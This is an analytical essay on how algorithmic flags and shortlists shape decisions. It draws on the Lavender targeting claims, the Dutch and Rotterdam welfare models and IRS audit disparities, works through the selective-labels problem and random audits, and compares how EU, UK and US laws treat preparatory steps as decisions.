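The shortest reported reviews come from disputed accounts of how the Israeli armed forces chose targets in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 published claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. Fortune (2024) summarised the claims but could not verify them. According to the officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets at one point included as many as 37,000 people. They said that the army knew the system was only about 90% accurate, but that they spent just seconds checking each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. One officer estimated 20 seconds, according to an extract from the original article in Longreads (2024).

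The IDF (2024) denies that its systems select targets. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must assess the expected harm to civilians before deciding whether to strike. The IDF says that a second tool, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine, and that analysts must independently check the basis for each suggestion.

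The IDF's statement sets out what its rules require, while the officers described what they said happened in practice. Both accounts could be accurate if officers did not follow the rules. Neither includes records of how long each review took or how many names reviewers rejected, which would help settle the question. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Even on the IDF's account, Habsora influences which objects analysts examine, much as a flag does.

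If the officers' figures are right, checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, and around 3,700 of the people listed would be there by mistake. Confirming that each person is a man can remove women from the list, but nearly all the men listed by mistake would pass because the check can't distinguish civilians from fighters. Independently examining the intelligence, as the IDF's rules require, could find many more of these mistakes, but only if officers had the time and information to do it. Mistakes can't be reversed after a strike, as they can when a benefits office repays a claimant it wrongly refused.

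## Cases that are never examined

Reviewers record the false positives they correct, but false negatives go unrecorded because nobody examines those cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. A label is the established truth about a case, such as whether a claim was fraudulent, and an organisation learns it only for the cases that someone examines. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for judging a new system therefore come from the decision process that its designers want to improve.

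Suppose two benefits offices each receive 10,000 claims, and each has its own model, which flags 200 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims among them | 20 | 20 |
| Flags that prove correct | 10% | 10% |
| Fraudulent claims among the 9,800 others | 5 | 380 |
| Share of all fraud that the model finds | 80% | 5% |

The offices' records contain only the top three rows, where the models look equally good. But Model A does 40 times better than random selection and Model B only 2.5 times better.

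The same thing happens in many other fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on it in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, lending, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. A bank, for instance, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for uneven examination. If an office examined one in ten of its claims from students, they can count each examined claim as ten. But *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that such corrections normally require almost every kind of case to have had some chance of examination. A strict cut-off breaks this condition because claims below it have no chance of being examined. This helps explain why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence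 of expert consistency*, say that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the selection.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between human decision-makers. If one inspector examines twice as many claims as a colleague with a similar caseload, the extra examinations show what the colleague is missing. This doesn't work when an algorithm applies the same cut-off to every claim.

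### Training new models on old investigations

The gap in the records can grow when an organisation uses them to train its next model. Suppose a city has 5,000 claims from the north and 5,000 from the south, and 10% of the claims in each district contain a fault. In the first round, staff review 200 claims, 150 of them from the north because of a campaign there. The designers then train a model on the results, treating every claim without a recorded fault as sound, including the 9,800 that nobody reviewed. In the second round, the model chooses which 200 claims staff will review.

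| | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims with a fault | 500 | 500 |
| First round: claims reviewed | 150 | 50 |
| First round: faults found | 15 | 5 |
| Recorded faults per 1,000 claimants | 3 | 1 |
| Second round: claims reviewed | 200 | 0 |
| Second round: faults found | 20 | 0 |
| Recorded faults per 1,000 claimants, both rounds | 7 | 1 |

After the first round, the north looks three times as risky as the south, so a model with no other information sends every review there. After the second round, the north looks seven times as risky, although the districts differ only in how often staff checked them. The office has little reason to suspect a problem, because in both rounds 10% of its reviews find a fault.

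The Dutch tax authority created a loop of this kind with its monitoring list, a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe report in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* that people stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. During that time, the authority's risk models flagged any signal about them and sent it to a caseworker, which gave officials more opportunities to find fraud or to see it where there was none. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test the models. The testing was as much of a problem as the training, because a model that has learned to recognise the kind of people on a list will do well when tested on the same list, whether or not those people did anything wrong.

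Some suspicions were also mistaken for findings as they passed between offices. Officials used a box labelled "1x1" to mark people whose cases needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre thought it meant proven fraud, and proven fraud would have taken away those people's right to a personal payment plan. Enbergs and colleagues don't estimate how many false accusations the loop added.

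Designers can avoid the loop in the table by training only on reviewed claims. The two districts would then look the same, with faults in 15 of 150 claims and 5 of 50. But if staff had reviewed only ten southern claims, they would have had a 35% chance of finding no faults. A model that rated the south as safe on that basis would make the kind of lasting underestimate that Li, Raymond and Bergman's bonus for unfamiliar applicants is meant to prevent. An overestimate is more likely to correct itself, because the office will investigate more of those claims and find fewer faults than expected.

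### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated, on average, the 1,000 with the highest scores. The city had trained the model only on people it had investigated. It gave Lighthouse Reports the model and its code, and accidentally disclosed the training data.

The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Age had the most influence, and younger people got higher scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. The city retrained the model every year, which should eventually have corrected any overestimate for young people, but the version it used in 2020 and 2021 was still trained on only those 52.

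The city had investigated some of the people in the training data at random, some because of the model's scores, some after anonymous tips and some in themed investigations, which could cover, for instance, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains how this mixture can mislead a model. If tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations do, and more of the tips are about women, the model will learn to associate women with fraud. The journalists couldn't check whether this had happened, because the city withheld the results of the individual investigations.

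About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% of those the city had picked at random. The random sample makes it possible to estimate how many rule-breakers the model would have missed. If 21% of 30,000 recipients had broken a rule, there would be 6,300 rule-breakers. The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection, so about 32% of the people it picked would have broken a rule. That is 315 out of 1,000, compared with 210 for random selection. The model would then have found about 5% of the rule-breakers each year, and two-thirds of the people it sent for investigation would have done nothing wrong. An AI ethicist who looked at the city's test results for Lighthouse Reports called the model "essentially random guessing", which is slightly harsh given its improvement over random selection.

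### Random audits in the United States

The direct remedy for selective labels is to examine some cases at random, as DWP does for its control sample. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this on a large scale. Each year from 2010 to 2014, its National Research Program picked about 13,500 to 15,500 tax returns at random and checked almost every line of them. These research audits made up about 2% of all audits. The IRS chose the rest by other means, such as fixed rules, risk scores and examiners' judgement.

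*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used both kinds of audit to investigate whether the IRS treated Black taxpayers differently. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then compared these probabilities with the audit records for 148 million tax returns from 2014.

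Two methods gave different estimates of the racial gap in audit rates. The first split each return between the two groups according to the probability that the taxpayer was Black. It gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9. This method tends to understate the gap, because a return with a 50% probability counts half towards each group, which makes the groups look more alike. The second method fitted a straight line showing how the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black, and compared the two ends of the line. It gave a ratio of 4.7. This method tends to overstate the gap, because names and neighbourhoods are also related to other things that attract audits, such as low income. The true ratio should therefore be between 2.9 and 4.7. Records of about 2.5 million North Carolina voters, most of whom had stated their race, supported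 this reasoning.

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited claimants more often than other people, but by the researchers' main estimate this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. An automated program called the Dependent Database, which had no information about race, selected about three-quarters of the audits of claimants.

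Ordinary audit records could reveal the gap but not explain it, because they don't show what the IRS would have found if it had audited other people. The random research audits do show this, so Elzayn and colleagues treated the EITC claimants who had received them as if they were the whole pool. They ranked these claimants according to different goals and selected enough from the top to match the real audit rate of 1.45%.

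| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By true overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By predicted total of unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By true total of unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap in audit rates reverses when the goal is to find all unreported tax rather than just overclaimed credits. The size of a credit depends largely on how many children a person claims, and Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't meet the legal requirements. But the people who owed the most were usually business owners who had hidden so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and few of them were Black. Official documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people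 who don't qualify for credits. Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other kinds of unreported tax.

The goal explains only part of the gap, which would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96 if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits. Errors in prediction probably account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs on a tax return, and the father's details are missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

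Changing the goal would also make the average audit more expensive. An audit of an EITC claimant with a substantial business costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, whom it mostly audits by letter. Selecting by predicted unreported tax would raise the share of audits that go to claimants with such businesses from 3% to 93%, and the average cost from about $34 to $345. If the number of audits stayed the same, the extra cost would be worthwhile, because the average audit would uncover about $4,200 more. With a fixed budget, however, the IRS would uncover much less. About $34,000 pays for 1,000 audits aimed at credits, which uncover about $5 million in overclaims. The same money would pay for only about 100 audits selected by predicted unreported tax, which would uncover about $1 million. Elzayn and colleagues found that ranking people by total unreported tax would still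 reduce the racial gap if the IRS kept the share of business audits as it was.

### How the IRS changed its selection

In May 2023, the head of the IRS acknowledged the disparities. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), the agency then largely replaced its old scoring model for EITC returns and developed two machine-learning models to test, one of which focuses on business expenses. It also cut the number of EITC audits it began from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, and moved staff to other work. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the gap among taxpayers as a whole, but they don't by themselves make selection among EITC claimants more equal. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

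The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a feedback loop in how the IRS planned its audits. Its *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that when a taxpayer didn't answer an audit letter, the IRS counted the audit as having found an error. The IRS's own research suggested that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it could end up selecting the kinds of people who don't answer letters, whether or not they owed anything. Random selection would not solve this problem, because the results would be just as misleading if the IRS still recorded silence as an error.

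By 2026, the IRS was using more AI with fewer staff. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency had 43 AI projects for finding fraud and unpaid tax in June 2025, 18 of them in operation. In most cases, the software gives a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead. But the IRS's research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. By December 2025, the agency had also carried out only 2 of the 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO reports, including the one on EITC audits. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026.

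IRS head Frank Bisignano has told Congress that technology is helping the agency target its audits more efficiently, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The totals don't show this so far. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS began about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, while revenue from all audits fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Revenue is only a rough guide to targeting, since much of it may come from companies or from audits that began earlier. A higher success rate would not prove Bisignano right either, because an agency that audits fewer people can keep to the top of its list, where more of the flags are correct. Its success rate will then rise even if the software is no better.

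The IRS has also begun using AI to help choose the returns for its research audits. The selection can still be random as long as every return has a known chance of being picked. If the software gives one kind of return a chance of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10,000, analysts can count each of the second kind ten times as heavily. If it gives some returns no chance, analysts will again have no audit results for them.

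### The cost of random checks

In the earlier example, an office reviews 200 flagged claims out of 10,000 and finds 20 of the 100 frauds. If it uses 40 of those reviews for randomly chosen unflagged claims instead, it will find about 16 frauds, or slightly more if it drops the flags with the lowest scores. The number of honest people it examines will rise only from 180 to 184. When the total number of reviews is fixed, random checks mostly shift the burden of being examined from honest people who look suspicious to honest people who don't.

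Those people can fairly object that nobody had any reason to examine them. In the American case, taxpayers had, on average, about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a research audit in a given year, far below the 3% chance that a Black EITC claimant had of an ordinary audit. However, a line-by-line research audit is much more work for the taxpayer than a letter about one or two items.

How many random checks an organisation needs depends on how rare the missed cases are. If a share p of the unflagged cases are faulty, and the organisation wants 95% confidence that its estimate is within a fraction r of the true figure, it needs about

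n = 3.84 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

checks, assuming a large pool.

| Share of unflagged cases that are faulty | Checks needed to be within half of the true figure | Checks needed to be within a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 60 | 250 |
| 4% | 370 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 61,000 |

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many faulty cases the random checks find. Getting within 50% of the true figure takes roughly 15 faulty cases, which means about 1,500 checks when only 1% of cases are faulty. A small office making 40 random checks a year would need almost 40 years. A national agency could do it in one year, or combine several years of checks as Elzayn and colleagues did.

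Rougher questions need far fewer checks. An office that wanted to know whether its model was more like Model A or Model B could examine 100 unflagged claims at random. It would have a 98% chance of finding at least one fraud with Model B, but only a 5% chance with Model A. If 300 random checks find no faults, the true rate is probably below 1%.

Random checks reveal only what examiners can find. When the IRS uses its research audits to estimate how much tax individuals fail to report, it adjusts for what its examiners probably missed. According to GAO, this adjustment raises the estimate from $145 billion to $278 billion.

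Random selection is not an option in some fields. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) predicts whether patients will recover from neurological injury. Treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes the answer, and no hospital could assign those treatments at random to improve its data. The paper instead uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to the patients whose outcome nobody observed, and evaluates the model separately on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly suggest filling gaps in the data with expert judgement where experts consistently agree. Both approaches are better than ignoring the missing cases, but experts who agree may share the same mistake, and nobody can check without the real outcomes.

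## Legal tests of when a preparatory step counts as the decision

Some organisations will explain their selections, or check them for bias, only if a law requires it. Laws on automated decisions can require it, but most apply only when software plays a large enough part in a decision, and each law describes that part in different words. This section compares the laws using three invented systems, two of them from earlier examples.

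- A benefits office uses software to flag 200 of 10,000 claims for possible fraud. An official examines each flagged claim in full and decides it. The office pays the other 9,800 without examining them.
- An employer uses software to pick the top 10 of 500 applicants. A manager interviews the ten and hires one. Nobody reads the other 490 applications.
- A hospital uses software to put emergency patients in order of urgency. Staff call them in that order, and a doctor decides how to treat each one.

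### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

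The word "solely" seems to exclude all three systems, because a person makes the formal decision in each. But the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), read the article more broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

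The court found that the score met all three conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court considered it broad enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision must be solely automated. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court that referred the case had found that banks drew "strongly" on the score, and that a low one led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

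The argument works because it treats the score as the decision, so it doesn't matter that someone at the bank acts on the score.

The court also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not have to give anyone this information, because it would have made no decision. The bank could not provide it either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling places the duty to comply on the credit agency rather than just on the lender.

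The weak point is the evidence that banks relied on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the court took this evidence from the German court's description. As with any low override rate, refusals in almost all cases don't prove that banks simply followed the score. The same score could also count as a decision when used by one bank but not by another, and the agency may be unable to tell which is the case.

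The ruling applies well to a shortlist. The court considered only what happens after a low score, so it didn't matter whether banks used their own judgement about people with high scores. Similarly, the manager judges the ten applicants on the list but rejects the other 490 clearly because they aren't on it, since nobody read their applications.

Later rulings have both extended and limited this protection. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had found that no automated decision was made, because advisers at the public employment service had the final say. The higher court sent the case back so that the lower court could establish how far the estimate determined what advisers did. The employment service used the algorithm on its own clients, so the principle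 is not limited to scores that one company sells to another.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people can demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. A rejected applicant could then learn what would have put them in the top ten. But a company that claims trade secrecy can send the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

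The fraud flag is harder to classify. If an official examines a flagged claim in full and then refuses it, the official hasn't drawn strongly on the flag, so the refusal is not solely automated. The flag could itself count as a decision if being flagged significantly affects the claimant. The effect would probably be significant if the claimant went three months without benefit, but probably not if payment was only a day late.

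In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract, while keeping the word "solely".

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 first classifies systems by their intended use. An annex lists high-risk uses, which are legal but carry duties concerning accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The list includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications", to assess eligibility for essential public benefits, and to prioritise emergency patients.

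Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so exempting systems because they have that oversight would defeat the Act's purpose.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, including those that perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Commission interprets this exemption narrowly, so it covers fewer flags and shortlists than the wording might suggest. The task must come before the assessment and have very little effect on it. Translating an application or showing an official the relevant law qualifies, but evaluating the case or recommending an outcome doesn't.

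The exemption also never applies to profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their behaviour, health or performance at work. Software that scores applicants or claimants does this. The Commission's example of a tool that does not is customs software that estimates the risk of goods from details such as their route and container number. The exemption is therefore mainly useful for software that handles documents or facts without evaluating people.

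The Commission's examples closely match the three invented systems:

- A tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler then assesses each one, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or possible refusal.
- A tool that gives recruiters a list such as the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even if they can override it. It is enough that the tool "appreciably influences" the process.
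- A tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment.

The category excludes a system that only suggests which official should handle a benefit application. The Home Office similarly defended its visa tool as a way of assigning files, but the tool also rated applicants' risk. Software that schedules medical appointments falls outside the emergency category because it doesn't deal with life-threatening emergencies. Yet the European Commission counts a system that prioritises applications for unemployment support as high-risk, partly because it affects when people get help. A public hospital's waiting list could raise the same concern, and the draft does not make clear why the two should be treated differently.

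The Act also covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act may therefore impose no duties on the use of a knock-out question that removes 100 applicants, although it does impose them on the use of a trained model that removes 20. Article 22 does not distinguish between rule-based software and trained models.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. The entry no longer has to summarise why the provider considers the system exempt, although authorities can still ask for the full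 assessment. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 6(3), according to the consolidated list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The July amendment also postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. If the hospital's software is high-risk because it is a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. A private employer's tool that is already on the market in December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and public authorities have until August 2030 to make older public-sector systems comply. The draft guidelines are not binding, and according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

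### Human involvement in Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. The new rules let organisations make most automated decisions without one of the EU's three justifications if those affected can contest the result and have a person intervene. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

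For the shortlist, the result of the British test depends on what counts as the decision. If the decision is whom to hire, the manager's interviews are clearly meaningful involvement. If each rejection is a separate decision, no human was involved in 490 of them. The second reading seems better, because data protection law protects individuals and each applicant receives their own rejection.

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or healthcare, must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that serves to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

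- know how to interpret the output;
- analyse it together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to change the decision.

California's wording is more precise than Britain's and harder to satisfy with a cursory review. Suppose the employer has a recruiter spend one minute on each of the 490 applications, about eight hours in total. In Britain, the employer could argue that this review is meaningful, but in California it would have to show that the recruiter analysed the relevant information in that minute and could have put an applicant back on the list.

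Both tests clear the fraud flag, because the official examines every flagged claim. They look only at how a person reviews the selected cases.

### Weight and influence in New York City and Colorado

New York City has enforced its law on hiring software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The law covers tools whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion when screening candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

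The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" by how much weight the employer gives the output. The law applies if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The top-10 list qualifies, because the software's ranking is the only reason the 490 go no further. Suppose instead that the manager receives all 500 names in order of score and reads only the first 50. The employer could say that the manager weighs experience more heavily than the score, and that might be true of the 50 applications the manager reads, but the score would still have determined which 50 those were.

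Colorado's test is broader. Its 2024 AI law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* says that the state postponed the law from February to June 2026, while the law faced industry criticism and a legal challenge. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says that the new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

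Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, which the National Law Review paraphrases as playing a meaningful role. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the law covers predictions and recommendations in areas including employment, healthcare and essential government services. When such a tool contributes to an adverse decision, an employer must describe the tool's role to the person affected within 30 days, according to CFO Dive.

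A fraud flag plausibly plays a meaningful role in a refusal, because the official would probably not have examined the claim without it. The office could reply that the evidence in the file led to the refusal and the flag only led someone to open it. The words "materially influence" don't settle which view is right.

### The three systems under each test

The table gives the most likely result for each system. "Yes" means the test covers the software's part in the process, which may create legal duties but doesn't make the system illegal.

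| Law | Status in December 2026 | Fraud flag | Top-10 list | Urgency queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Probably not, unless selection itself does serious harm | Probably, for the 490 | Possibly, if the wait does serious harm |
| EU AI Act | Duties start in December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK data law | In force | Probably not | Probably, for the 490 | Possibly, if the wait does serious harm |
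| California privacy rules | Duties start in January 2027 | No | Yes, for the 490 | Probably not |
| New York City hiring law | In force | No | Yes | No |
| Colorado law | Due to start in January 2027 | Probably, if it applies to the office | Yes | Unclear |

All six laws probably cover the shortlist. An employer who says that the software makes no decisions therefore has a weak defence under any of them. (US discrimination law, under which Derek Mobley is suing Workday, is a separate matter.)

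The hospital's queue is hard to fit under most of these laws because they were written for decisions that grant or refuse something. California's rules, for example, cover the provision or denial of healthcare. The hospital denies nobody care, so a patient who waits an extra hour has no refusal to contest. California's privacy law also excludes most medical records, which other laws protect.

The laws differ most in how they treat the fraud flag. On a literal reading, Article 22 applies to the 9,800 claims that the office pays without human involvement. Paying a claim has a legal effect, so these payments are solely automated decisions that need a legal basis, though few claimants would complain about them. The 200 claimants whom the software selected might want protection, but on this reading Article 22 doesn't cover them, because a person decides their cases.

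### How broad the test should be

A law that treated every preparatory step as a decision would be unworkable. Even an employer who searches applications for a word or sorts them by date affects which ones are read first. Narrow tests exclude such searching and sorting, and they let organisations know in advance which duties they have.

A narrow test is also safer when meeting it has severe consequences. Article 22 prohibits what it covers unless an exception applies. If the hospital's queue counted as a solely automated decision, the hospital would probably need a law authorising it or each patient's explicit consent, which an unconscious patient can't give. Strict rules could also lead employers to return to having recruiters skim CVs, which none of these definitions covers, even though software sometimes treats applicants more equally than recruiters do.

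Regulators have taken the cost of compliance seriously. An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for instance by providing a score that is a key factor, but the regulator removed this after businesses objected. In their July amendment, the European Parliament and Council mention a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected", which they attribute to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Those delays are a stronger reason to postpone the duties, as the amendment does, than to narrow the definition.

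The main argument for a broad test is that organisations control how they divide up a process. They can buy the score from another company, split one tool into several modules or put a person at the end. The CJEU warned that treating the score as merely preparatory could let companies circumvent Article 22. The European Commission says for the same reason that regulators should assess linked modules as one system. Tests of human involvement are easier to get around, because an organisation can pass them by improving its review while leaving the selection unchanged.

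Much of this conflict arises because laws attach heavy duties to a single definition. A prohibition needs a narrow definition, but a duty to tell people what the software did is much less burdensome and can apply more widely. Colorado has moved in this direction. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) report in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the new law drops mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, which they count among the most burdensome parts of the old law. The new law still covers tools that only influence a decision.

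If the benefits office had the same duty as a Colorado employer, it might need to add only a few sentences to its refusal letters, saying that software had selected the claim for examination. Claimants could then ask why. But the duty arises only after an adverse decision, so a claimant whom the official cleared after a three-month investigation would still not learn that software had started it.

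## Measures of influence, compared on one example

A benefits office that had to tell claimants how much its software affected their refusals could give several very different figures. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims in a year, 500 of them fraudulent. Its software flags 400 claims. Officials examine the flagged claims, make no mistakes, and refuse the fraudulent ones. At the end of each day, an official authorises payment of the unflagged claims without opening the files, so a person makes every formal decision.

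| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Honest | 280 | 9,220 | 9,500 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

### Five simple measures

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal decisions that the software makes | 0 ÷ 10,000 | 0% |
| Claims that no person examines | 9,600 ÷ 10,000 | 96% |
| Refusals that come through a flag | 120 ÷ 120 | 100% |
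| Override rate | 280 ÷ 400 | 70% |
| Gain over random selection | (120 ÷ 400) ÷ (500 ÷ 10,000) = 30% ÷ 5% | 6 times |

The share of formal decisions can be worked out from the office's rules alone, and it shows who must answer for a refusal under those rules. Any organisation can reduce the algorithm's share to 0% by having someone press a button. In this example, one official settles 9,600 claims a year without knowing anything that could justify treating any claim differently from the others.

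The 96% is the share of the pool that gets no human attention. An office can calculate it from a log of the files that staff open. Staff could reduce it to zero by opening every remaining file for ten seconds, which would take about 27 hours in total. But the figure depends mainly on how many staff the office has. It is little help in judging the software, because 96% of claims would also go unexamined if officials drew 400 at random.

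Finding out how many refusals came through a flag requires a record of how each claim reached an official, and such records are often incomplete. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* points out that when a compulsory system closes off an approach officials could legally have taken, the official record contains no sign of that approach, and a court has no basis to ask why it is missing. An office can also classify cases to suit itself. If 30 of the 120 refused claims had attracted both a tip-off and a flag, the office could count those under tip-offs and report that 75% of refusals came through a flag.

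The override rate shows how often officials disagree with a flag. Every refusal in this office depends on a flag, even though an override rate of 70% suggests a lot of independence. Flagging more claims could raise the rate further. Suppose the office flags another 400, of which only 20 are fraudulent. Officials then override 660 of 800 flags, or 82.5%, and the gain over random selection falls from 6 to 3.5. Both figures make the software look less influential, yet it now leads to 140 refusals instead of 120.

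The gain over random selection measures how well the software picks. To calculate it, the office must estimate how common fraud is in the whole pool, which it can do only by examining some claims at random. Software that flagged 400 honest claims would have a gain of zero, but it would still send 400 honest people for investigation and let every fraudulent claim through. The highest possible gain depends on how common fraud is. It is 20 in this office, where 5% of claims are fraudulent, and would be 2 if half were.

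### How many outcomes change

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens with the algorithm and what would have happened under a baseline. For each claim, let p be the chance that officials refuse it when the software selects, and q the chance that they refuse it under the baseline. Then

influence = sum of |p − q| over all claims ÷ N,

where N is the number of claims and the vertical bars mean that increases and decreases both count as positive.

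Take random selection of 400 claims as the baseline. Every claim then has a 4% chance of examination. Officials pay all the honest claims whichever way they select, so only the 500 fraudulent ones can change. The 120 that the software flags go from a 4% chance of refusal to certain refusal, while the 380 that it misses go from 4% to zero:

(120 × 0.96 + 380 × 0.04) ÷ 10,000 = (115.2 + 15.2) ÷ 10,000 = 1.3%.

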